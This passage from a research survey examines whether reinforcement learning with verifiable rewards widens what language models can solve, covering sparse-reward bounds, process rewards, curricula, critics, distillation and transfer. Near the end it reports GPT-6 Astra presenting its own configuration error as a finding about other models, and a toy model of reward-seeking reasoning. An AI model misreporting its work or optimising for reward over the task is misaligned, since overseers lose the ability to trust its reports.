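| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the loss, though the gains over the base model are small (0.2 points on MATH-500, or one problem). Extending this training to 2,048 steps lowered overall pass@128 because the model forgot easier problems, but pass@128 kept rising on problems the base model had never solved. This fits ProRL's mixed record, because a base model has little to forget where it does badly, so the gains show up in the total.

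According to Zhou's *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses occur among borderline problems, which have a pass rate between roughly 0.2% and 10%. Often every attempt at such a problem in a training group fails, and the model then learns nothing from it. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep narrowing the range of approaches the model tries, so it may settle on a wrong approach before training has reinforced the rare correct one. Zhou expects that raising the temperature afterwards wouldn't bring the correct approach back, but hasn't tested this.

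Qwen2.5-7B behaved roughly as this account predicts. Over three training runs on competition problems, its average single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. Zhou then identified risky problems, which the base model had failed in all eight attempts, and replaced the reward on them with a penalty for drifting from the base model. Accuracy rose to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%. The breakdown by problem type is less reliable, because it lists 654 lost problems among the borderline ones but only 201 among all problems, and these two figures can't be counts on the same scale.

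Problems the base model could not solve remained unsolved under both methods. Zhou treats this as a test, since real expansion should produce new correct answers on those problems. But ordinary RLVR slightly raised pass@256 on MATH-500, from 96.2% to 97.2%, so even the standard method doesn't always shrink the range of problems a model can solve.

### One result, two readings

Either side could cite the results of *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026). The study followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on school maths problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%.

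Bangera and Gupta call this reweighting. The model could already solve nearly every problem given enough attempts, and training made it more likely to succeed on the first. They also planted arithmetic errors in the model's reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal values. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint, which suggests that training had not changed how the model represents such errors. They did find a change at the final answer.

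The same rise in pass@256 can also be read as evidence that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve. That is the more natural reading under the test Yue and colleagues used, because on their view training should not raise pass@k at large k.

The results are too weak to support either conclusion. The researchers measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the rise from 94.5% to 96.9% means the model solved 124 problems instead of 121, a difference that a few lucky guesses could explain. They also took the first checkpoint after 200 steps of RLVR, so they never compared the trained model with the model before training. And the model's unchanged ability to register arithmetic errors is weak evidence about whether it learned to plan solutions differently.

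### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Lifan Yuan and colleagues, who ran the string-function experiment, define a new skill as a strategy that lets a model solve problems it previously could not, by systematically combining abilities it already has. Someone who favours the reweighting view can reply that the model already had all of these abilities and that training only made it use them more consistently.

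Training can give a model a new ability by reweighting what the base model already does. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model will complete the task 12% of the time. Training has only made already common steps more likely, but the model can now solve a problem that the base model would not have solved in any realistic number of attempts.

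The second measure matters more for practical purposes. A mathematician's proof can be new even if every lemma in it was already known. Similarly, a system that could reliably chain known steps into longer and longer solutions would keep extending what it could do.

But the distinction matters, because the two kinds of ability have different limits. If training can only combine familiar steps, problems that need an unfamiliar one should stay unsolved, and in these experiments they mostly did. Sun and colleagues' model learned to simulate combined motions but scored near zero on problems that depended on noticing special repeating paths. Accuracy in *OMEGA* also stayed near zero in most settings that called for a new strategy. These experiments used small models and short training runs. The proofs that OpenAI's models found in October 2026 show that larger systems can produce new constructions,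 but they don't show that RLVR gave them that ability.

The evidence so far suggests that RLVR can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice if the model already has the component skills, practises simple combinations of them and succeeds some of the time at the start. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that pass/fail feedback alone can teach a step the base model almost never takes.

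### What would count as defeat

The reweighting view would be hard to defend if a model trained only on pass/fail verdicts solved many problems that its base model still failed after as many attempts as the training had used. Few studies give the base model that many attempts. In the Manufactoria experiment, each training step used 768 attempts, so the 450 steps before the breakthrough used about 346,000. Divided among the 100 test problems, that would give the base model nearly 3,500 attempts at each, but it got 128. The comparison should also allow rare tokens to be sampled and use problems whose answers are hard to guess. Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this test, and a similar result on real mathematics or software would largely refute the view that RLVR adds no new solutions.

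The expansion view would be wrong if the base model caught up under those conditions even on tasks chosen to favour expansion, with known skills and problems at the edge of the model's competence. The widening gap in the string-function experiment would then be an effect of stopping at 1,024 attempts. The view would hold only for invented tasks if repeated training runs on fresh, difficult maths problems kept producing no more new solutions than expected by chance, as in Zhou's out-of-reach group.

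## What happens when almost every attempt fails

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. The model will complete the task about once in 37,600 attempts, because $0.9^{100}$ is about 0.000027. If it trains with a group-relative method on groups of 16 attempts, only about one group in 2,350 will contain a success, and the model will learn nothing from the others.

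Now suppose a program checks each step, and the model can retry a step until it passes. Each step takes 1.11 tries on average, so the whole task takes about 111 tries. Without step checks, the verdict on one attempt at the whole task conveys about 0.0004 bits on average, while the 111 step verdicts together convey about 52 bits.

The pass rate on a long task is also very sensitive to the success rate on each step:

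| Success rate per step | 10-step task | 30-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4.2% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

A model can therefore need only a modest improvement to complete the 100-step task fairly often, yet almost never get a pass to learn from.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how many verdicts a simplified language model needs, depending on how good it was before reinforcement learning. Each possible next token has a fixed list of numbers, $\phi$, that describes it in context. Training adjusts only a list of weights, $w$, and the model turns weighted sums into probabilities:

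$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{e^{\langle w,\, \phi(x, y_{<i}, y_i)\rangle}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\langle w,\, \phi(x, y_{<i}, y')\rangle}}$$

This is like training only the last layer of a real language model. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, made up of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. An attempt passes only if every token matches.

The proof also assumes a margin $\gamma$, meaning that some set of weights, scaled to length 1, scores the correct token at least $\gamma$ higher than any other token whenever the response so far is right. A larger $\gamma$ makes right and wrong tokens easier to tell apart.

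Consider the problems on which the base model has at least a probability $\alpha$ of writing the correct response. To raise the average probability on these to $1 - \varepsilon$, a version of policy gradient needs a number of verdicts of order

$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the cost of searching, since a model that succeeds once in 37,600 attempts needs that many on average to find a success. The $1/\varepsilon$ is the cost of accuracy, and halving the margin quadruples the total.

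A developer usually cares about the error over all problems, including those where the base model is hopeless. To get this error below $\varepsilon$, the model must learn to solve nearly all of them, so the cost depends on the base model's chances on its weakest problems. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu measure those chances with the likelihood quantile:

$$Q_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : P_x\big(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha\big) \le \varepsilon\}$$

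Here $q$ is the base model and $y^*(x)$ is the correct response to prompt $x$. Suppose $q$ succeeds once in 10 attempts on 90% of problems, once in 10,000 on another 9%, and no more often than randomly chosen tokens would on the last 1%.

| Target error | Likelihood quantile | Search cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 1 in $k^N$ | $k^N$ |

With 10 possible tokens and 128-token responses, $k^N$ is $10^{128}$, so no amount of computing would reach the 0.5% target by search.

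Better pretraining doesn't remove this barrier in the worst case. If a pretraining method has too few examples to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the likelihood quantile stays at the random-typing level on some sets of problems. With substantially more examples, pretraining can reach that error by itself, so reinforcement learning adds little. The lower bound covers every algorithm that learns from a base model and final pass/fail verdicts, so a better update rule wouldn't remove the barrier either.

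### What step-by-step checking changes

The barrier depends on outcome rewards, which grade only the finished response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also studied a form of process reward in which a checker reports after every token whether the response so far is correct. The model tries tokens at one position until one passes, then moves to the next position.

In the worst case, this lowers the number of verdicts from order $(k^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to order $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. With 10 possible tokens and a response length of 128, the search term falls from $10^{128}$ to 1,280. Longer responses still require more verdicts, but the number grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially. The base model also needs only a reasonable chance of producing each correct token after a correct beginning, not of producing the entire correct response.

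A simulation showed the same contrast between outcome and process rewards. The prompts came from 32 clusters, the correct responses were 128 tokens long, and the base model had less than one chance in a trillion of success on four of the clusters. After 4,000 steps with outcome rewards, the model had made no progress on those four, whereas process rewards raised its average chance of success on them.

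### How far the barrier applies to real models

The lower bound applies to the worst possible set of problems, such as one where practice on solvable problems gives no information about the others. Real problems often require some of the same skills. In the string-function experiment, for example, practice on pairs of functions helped Llama with longer chains. Training a real model also changes its internal features, which the proof holds fixed, and most real problems have many acceptable solutions.

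Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for signs of the barrier in Qwen3-8B by comparing its base and post-trained versions on MATH-500. Both versions failed all 64 attempts on the hardest problems. This is weak evidence of the barrier, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem would still fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect trouble when a base model almost never succeeds and has no other help. It doesn't show that training on a varied set of real tasks will get stuck.

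### Learning from one verdict per episode

Learning a long task doesn't always require exponentially many pass/fail verdicts. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a learner that takes a series of actions and gets one verdict at the end. One of its examples is a robot folding a pile of clothes, where checking the finished pile is easy but scoring each movement is hard.

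They assume that the chance of passing depends on a weighted sum of known features of the attempt, $\tau$:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \tau) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_* \cdot \phi(\tau)}}$$

The algorithm is given the features $\phi$ but has to learn the weights $w_*$. It favours actions that might still turn out well, given what it hasn't yet learned about the weights. The upper bound on how many fewer successes it gets than the best policy over $N$ episodes grows as $\sqrt{N}$, so running a hundred times more episodes cuts the bound on the average loss per episode to about a tenth. The bound grows only polynomially with the number of actions.

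Learning is feasible here because a partly good attempt passes more often than a bad one, so every verdict gives some information about the same weights. But the bound also contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, and $\kappa$ is at least $1/(p(1-p))$ for every attempt, where $p$ is that attempt's chance of passing. If some attempts pass only once in 37,600 times, $\kappa$ is at least 37,600. If their chance of passing shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, $\kappa$ grows exponentially, which makes the bound exponential again. The formula for $p$ never gives exactly zero, so it can't describe a strict checker that never passes a flawed attempt.

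Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, found that the number of episodes needed to learn from feedback given only at the end depends heavily on the task's structure, not just its length. For tasks whose situations a learner can explore well, that number grows with the cube of the length. But they also constructed a task only two steps long, with $d$ unknown quantities in its reward, where a learner given feedback after each step needs roughly $d^2$ episodes to reach a fixed accuracy, while one given feedback only at the end needs a number exponential in $d$.

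### Practising on shorter tasks

When a model rarely succeeds at a hard task, developers give it something besides pass/fail results on that task. A system meant to improve by itself can't rely on this help if it has to come from people or a stronger model, because the system can use only its environment and its own computation.

A curriculum, which orders tasks by difficulty, can need very little outside help. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time passes 10-step tasks 35% of the time, so it gets plenty of useful feedback. If practice raises its pass rate on 10-step tasks to 90%, its success rate per step is about 99%. It will then pass a 100-step task about 37% of the time, if the task involves the same kinds of steps.

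Huang and colleagues analysed this process in a small transformer that could already carry out single steps but had to learn which instruction to apply at each point. They found that the strength of the update from tasks of length $L$ is roughly proportional to

$$\Delta^L (1 - \Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the probability of the right step minus that of an unrelated wrong one. While $\Delta$ is well below 1, $\Delta^L$ is tiny for long tasks, so short tasks provide almost all of the learning. As the model masters the short tasks, $1 - \Delta$ shrinks and they teach it less, but by then longer tasks may have begun to provide a signal.

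The handover from one task to the next is smooth if the next task is only a few times longer. If it is much longer, the model has to become extremely reliable on the short task before the long one provides any useful signal. Its score on the long task stays near zero for a long time and then jumps.

Huang and colleagues found similar behaviour in real models trained on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached over 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained on products of two 3-digit or two 4-digit numbers. When it trained only on 5-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixture had small gaps between lengths, such as every length from 3 to 9 digits, the model learned the lengths one after another. With large gaps, such as 3, 6 and 9 digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero.

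A program can generate the problems and answers for a multiplication curriculum, so no person or stronger model has to help. But multiplication is unusually favourable because long products use the same procedure as short ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also need rare skills that never come up in easier ones. In that case, someone has to find intermediate tasks that teach those skills, unless the model can invent the tasks itself, as the self-play systems tried to do.

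### Demonstrations before reinforcement learning

Supervised training on demonstrations can get a model past the point where final verdicts provide almost no signal. Huang and colleagues proved this for the same small transformer. A demonstration shows the correct result of each step, so the model gets a useful correction at step 50 even if, on its own, it would almost never get that far without a mistake.

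Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined a few demonstrations with a curriculum. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote solutions to a few problems at the limit of the model's ability, including some it had never solved. The model trained on these solutions and then did ordinary group-relative training on problems of suitable difficulty. Each model went through three rounds, each using only 20 to 43 of the teacher's solutions.

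The model may still have had a pass rate of around 1% on some of the problems it failed 256 times, which is enough for an occasional success in ordinary training. If the pass rate is far lower, reinforcement learning alone has almost no successes to learn from, but a written solution may provide the step the model is missing.

Across five models and three maths benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the most newly solved problems. Its base version failed all 256 attempts on 170 of the 560 problems. The trained version solved 90 of those but failed to solve 21 that the base version had solved.

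With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR did better than the new method on two of the three benchmarks. Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt per problem, which suggests that the answer format or a length limit lowered its score. Part of the improvement may have come from fixing such problems.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's solutions from the effect of choosing problems by difficulty, so it isn't evidence that a curriculum alone can extend what a model can solve. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on only 103 of these solutions, but even a few dozen can carry a lot of information. If each was 1,000 tokens long, then at Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token they contained about 300,000 bits. A pass/fail verdict conveys at most one bit, so it would take at least 300,000 verdicts to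 convey as much.

That information came from another model. A laboratory can use this method to bring a small model closer to a large one, but its best model has no stronger teacher. That model could learn from its own rare successes, if it has any.

### Partial scores

A partial score can distinguish between failed attempts that a pass/fail verifier would treat alike. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, tested this on Qwen3.5-0.8B, which learned to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. One reward gave 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 for anything else. Another scored the overlap in words:

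$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and $R$ is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model answers "Pierre Curie", then $P$, $R$ and the score are all 0.5. A third reward used the same score, but gave 0.1 to an answer with no overlap if it was in the right format.

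The models trained in groups of five attempts, and early in training fewer than 5% of attempts matched exactly. At that rate, nearly four groups in five would contain no exact match, so the exact-match reward would provide no signal from them. These are the averages over three runs for each reward:

| Reward | Exact-match accuracy | Attempts that ended without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 27.1% | 22.8% |
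| Word overlap | 30.5% | 12.7% |
| Word overlap with credit for format | 30.7% | 5.0% |

The untrained model's accuracy was 9.2%. The accuracy column covers seven question sets, and the last column covers only the four that require combining several facts.

Models trained with partial scores did better even on exact matches, which those scores didn't directly reward. Much of their advantage on the multi-fact questions came from finishing more often. Among attempts that finished after two searches, the model trained on exact matches was the most accurate, at 38.6%, compared with 37.8% for word overlap and 34.1% for word overlap with credit for format.

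Jayadas and colleagues suspect that tied groups made the exact-match reward less effective, but they didn't record how often groups tied, and they tested only one small model. The exact-match reward came last in all three runs. A reward chosen in advance would do that by chance one time in 27. With longer training, one exact-match run overtook the corresponding run that gave credit for format. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an experiment with models of at least 3 billion parameters in which rewarding word overlap did worse, because the model stopped giving answers.

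The partial scores here needed no new source of information because they used the same reference answers as the exact-match reward. People supplied those answers, but in programming the environment can provide a partial score every time the model runs its code. Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment used the share of tests passed as its partial score. Someone still has to write the tests, and a program that passes some of them may use an entirely wrong approach, just as the answer "Pierre Curie" earns half marks despite naming the wrong person.

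### Written feedback

A written comment can explain what went wrong in a way that a partial score can't. In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to comment on each step of a solution. They rewarded this critic only for correctly judging whether the whole solution was right, so nobody had to mark individual steps.

When an attempt fails, the system has the model restart from the first step that the critic flags as wrong and from each earlier step, so an error flagged at step 5 leads to five restarts. The model can read the critic's comments as it works, including an explanation of the flagged error. Only the final answers of the new attempts determine the reward.

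Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately:

| Restart from | Comments shown | MATH-500 score | Failed attempts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | no | 74.6 | n/a |
| Flagged step only | no | 74.8 | 1.2% |
| Flagged step only | yes | 78.5 | 3.4% |
| Flagged and all earlier steps | no | 79.1 | 3.8% |
| Flagged and all earlier steps | yes | 84.6 | 6.8% |

The 6.8% in the last row reportedly applies to problems the model had otherwise never solved, so final pass/fail verdicts alone would have taught it nothing about them.

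Nearly half of the 10-point gain in the MATH-500 score came from restarts without comments. Restarting partway through helps because fewer steps remain. In the 100-step example, a model that starts from 50 correct steps finishes about once in 194 attempts instead of once in 37,600.

The critic was a pretrained model about the same size as the one it criticised, and in this training it learned only from final verdicts. It therefore added no outside information about the problems, but it used what it had learned to comment on particular steps. An autonomous system could do the same wherever it can check final answers.

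### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation gives a model feedback on every token without waiting for a success. The model, called the student, writes its own attempts, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. Training then reduces the difference between the student's probabilities and the teacher's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

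If the student gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the logarithm of the ratio is about 4.1, so the update pushes strongly against that token. If both give it 0.6, the logarithm is zero. An attempt of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 of these comparisons, whether or not its final answer is right.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a student model that learns only from text written by the teacher model doesn't get practice in the situations its own mistakes lead to. On-policy distillation corrects the student in those situations.

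Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reproduces a result from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, matching reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that one maths example took 1,800 GPU hours instead of 17,920, and that overall costs were 9 to 30 times lower.

As with other distillation, the saving depends on having a teacher that can already do the task. If that teacher learned from pass/fail verdicts, its training already included the slow search, and distillation only makes it easier to pass on the results.

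A model can act as its own teacher if it has extra information when it makes its predictions. In Patel's proposal for learning on the job, this information comes from the environment, as error messages and results recorded during a working session.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Most sources of step-by-step feedback make mistakes, though exact checkers such as Lean do not. Random mistakes may do surprisingly little harm. Suppose the step checker in the 100-step task wrongly passes one bad step in ten. About 1.1% of the steps it accepts will be wrong, and the model will still complete the task correctly about a third of the time. If the checker also rejects one good step in ten, the model needs about 122 step attempts instead of 111.

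Consistent mistakes are more dangerous, because training rewards whatever the judge wrongly approves of. A judge that scores every step has many more chances to make such mistakes than one that gives a single final verdict. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's proof avoids the problem by assuming every process reward is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to assess how often their critic located errors correctly. The rate rose from 8% to 68% during training, so the critic was still wrong about a third of the time at the end. When they added the critic's step scores to the reward, the MATH-500 score fell from 84.6 to 82.6. The difference is only 10 problems out of 500, but it supports their decision to use the critic only to guide new attempts and to base the reward on final answers.

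Imperfect step scores can still be better than none. A method called TANGO also trains a critic but turns its comments into step scores. It reached 81.4 on the same benchmark, compared with 74.6 for training on final verdicts alone.

A critic that learns from final verdicts also needs some successful attempts to learn from. If only one attempt in 37,600 passes, a critic that always predicts failure will be right 99.997% of the time without learning to recognise any errors. A system that trains its own critic therefore has to start it on easier tasks, and the critic may then be least reliable on hard tasks, where it would help the model most.

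## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work

Most of the work people want from AI has no verifier. A program can run unit tests, but it can't check whether a research question is worth asking or whether a report makes its main result hard to find. A developer who trains a model on mathematics and code therefore hopes for transfer, where training on one kind of task improves performance on another.

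Transfer also determines how much a model gains from a limited number of bits. Suppose people use a model equally often for 100 kinds of task, and RLVR covers only one of them. A trick that raises the success rate by 20 percentage points on that kind alone adds 0.2 points to the model's average, while a habit of checking answers that raises it by 20 points on every kind adds 20. Both might take the same number of verdicts to learn, and the verdicts can't show which one the model learned, because both earn the same reward on the training tasks.

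### Anthropic's curves and Ord's reply

Anthropic and Toby Ord disagreed in June 2026 about whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, states that every capability the company can measure "has so far followed the same curve", including hard-to-define ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Ord replied that abilities without a verifier improve less and may level off lower, in line with his earlier prediction that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would bring depth without much breadth.

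Both could be right for some time. An ability that gains half as much each month still has a rising curve, and until a curve flattens, it looks the same as one that will keep rising. Anthropic concedes that its trends may be S-curves and that more data and computing may not produce the judgement of a great researcher, though it considers a stall unlikely.

Its evidence on work that is harder to check comes from its own staff's use of Claude:

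| Measure | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the most open-ended coding sessions | about 26% | 76% | A Claude model |
| Suggesting a better next step than a researcher took | 51% | 64% | A Claude model |
| Quality of code compared with people's | Somewhat worse | About equal | Staff opinion |

For the next-step test, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour. Each Claude model was given only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, compared the proposal with the researcher's actual choice. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

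The two percentages in the table rose at very different rates. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) in open-ended sessions rose about ninefold in six months, while the odds of suggesting a better next step rose about 1.7-fold in five months. This gives Ord weak support. A choice of what to try next is harder to check than a bug fix, but two tests with different ceilings might not rise together even if the abilities behind them do.

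Tasks described as "open-ended" here can also be checkable. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two hours to find the obscure debugging setting responsible. Nobody had told Claude how to find the fault, but anyone could confirm the fix by checking whether the jobs stopped crashing. Ord would expect large gains on tasks like this too.

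A bigger gap in the argument is that, even if checkable and uncheckable abilities do rise together, practice on the checkable ones may not have raised the others. Each new Claude model may also have had better pretraining, more feedback from people or better tools. To measure transfer, a researcher has to compare the same model before and after RLVR.

### What training on maths does for code and science

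Karan and Du's scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B allow a rough estimate of this kind. These are the gains over the base model, in percentage points, from RLVR on maths problems alone and from low-temperature sampling, which needs no verdicts:

| Test | RLVR on maths | Low temperature only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 28.9 | 19.4 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 20.8 | 18.3 | 2.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 12.1 | 7.5 | 4.6 |

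Sampling at a low temperature gives nearly all of the large gain on code that maths training appeared to produce. The remaining 2.5 points are about four of HumanEval's 164 problems. By this rough estimate, between a quarter and a half of what pass/fail feedback added in maths carried over to code.

The same kind of training lowered Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's code score. In the Absolute Zero experiment, practice on code greatly improved a Qwen model's maths. This is weak evidence of transfer, because Qwen models can improve on maths even with random rewards.

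In the string-function experiment, Llama's skill at combining functions carried over to Countdown puzzles, but only if it had separately learned the basics of Countdown.

If transfer usually works like this, Ord's lower plateau is plausible. A model would at first get better at uncheckable work by picking up habits such as checking its work and breaking a problem into parts. Once it had those habits, further practice on mathematics would mostly improve its mathematics. It would have to learn the rest of what a task like editing a newspaper requires from other sources, such as text or the opinions of editors.

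But this is an extrapolation, because Countdown, HumanEval and GPQA all have answers that a program can check. These experiments measure transfer from one checkable task to another, and transfer to uncheckable work could be better or worse.

Training can also damage skills it doesn't target, but RLVR may do less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) compares how much each method changes a model by counting the positions where a token in the trained model's reasoning was not the base model's most likely token. These positions were substantially more common after supervised fine-tuning or distillation than after reinforcement learning. Changing a model less leaves fewer chances to overwrite what it knew, and Patel now sees this as the benefit of sparse feedback.

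However, token counts don't measure forgetting directly, and a small change can still hurt performance. Phi got worse at code, and Nguyen and colleagues' model forgot easier problems during long training on hard ones. So fine-tuning probably puts unrelated skills at more risk than RLVR does, but RLVR doesn't protect them.

### Epoch's test with its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The staff grade each result against the list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

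*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including successors to both. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two nearly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

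This result may reflect a stricter standard than benchmarks use, rather than a failure of transfer to real jobs, because work must meet every requirement to be accepted. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 in about 2% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, it would still fail nearly two times in three. A model could therefore be good at every part of the work and almost never produce something that Epoch would accept unrevised.

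Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Because solved tasks are removed, the collection will tend to show models failing at the tasks that remain.

The gap between the two leading models is also weak evidence about verifiers, because a single index can hide large differences even between checkable subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On mathematics alone, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, but on software engineering it scored 164 to Fable's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from fields such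 as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where tests are plentiful. A model's strengths depend partly on what it was trained on, which differs between companies.

Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart with too much information to read easily.

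A model trained mainly on checkable problems might well miss these things. In an RLVR task, somebody has already chosen the question and made sure the set-up works, so the model gets much more practice at answering than at noticing that an experiment is broken. Hong also found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

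But vague tasks are harder for people too, and a new employee would also need time to learn Epoch's style. On balance, the results mainly show that the work is hard, though the pattern of errors is some evidence that transfer is incomplete. A better test would use pairs of tasks that take an experienced employee equally long, where only one task in each pair has an objective check, and give both to the same model before and after RLVR.

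### Why some habits spread during training

Whether a model picks up a narrow trick or a general habit depends partly on how common each one is at the start and how much reward it brings. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a formula for this, inspired by population genetics. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that show some behaviour, and let $g$ be how much more reward those attempts earn on average than the rest, in standard deviations. Advantages within a group average zero, so attempts with the behaviour have an average advantage of $(1-q)g$ and the others have $-qg$. Each kind of attempt pushes the model in proportion to how often it occurs. The log-odds of the behaviour, $L = \ln(q/(1-q))$, therefore change at the rate

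$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2cg\,q(1-q)$$

where $t$ counts training batches and $c$ is a constant for the training recipe. At the same reward advantage, a behaviour in 1% of attempts gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one in half of them. The Beam team compared this formula with behaviour in 318 post-training runs. Starting share and reward advantage together predicted the changes better than starting share alone.

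A behaviour can also spread even if it doesn't itself increase reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits spread in reinforcement learning according to the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to the covariance between the trait and the advantage, whatever causes that covariance.

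The earlier model checks its answer in half of its attempts, and passes 60% of the time when it checks and 40% when it doesn't. Suppose it also writes in a confident tone in 80% of the attempts with a check and 20% of those without, and that tone has no effect on the answers. Confident attempts still pass 56% of the time and the others 44%, because confident attempts include a check more often. Training therefore makes the model more confident, and this push is 60% as strong as the push towards checking. In language models trained with the group-relative method, Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits actually changed.

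More varied training helps to separate useful habits from tricks. While a behaviour is rare, the formula implies that the time it takes to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting share. Now split the training evenly among $M$ kinds of task. A trick for one kind gets practice in only one attempt out of $M$, while a strategy that works everywhere gets practice in all of them. If both bring the same reward advantage, the general strategy becomes common first when

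$$M > \frac{\text{starting share of the trick}}{\text{starting share of the general strategy}}$$

For example, training that covered 50 kinds of task would favor a trick found in 10% of attempts over a general strategy found in 0.1%, but training that covered 200 would favor the general strategy.

This arithmetic leaves out competition between strategies and overlap between tasks, among other things, but more careful models give similar results. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of reward-seeking reasoning, in which an AI system earns reward by thinking about what will be rewarded. The rarer this reasoning is before training, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate. When rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic axes, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line.

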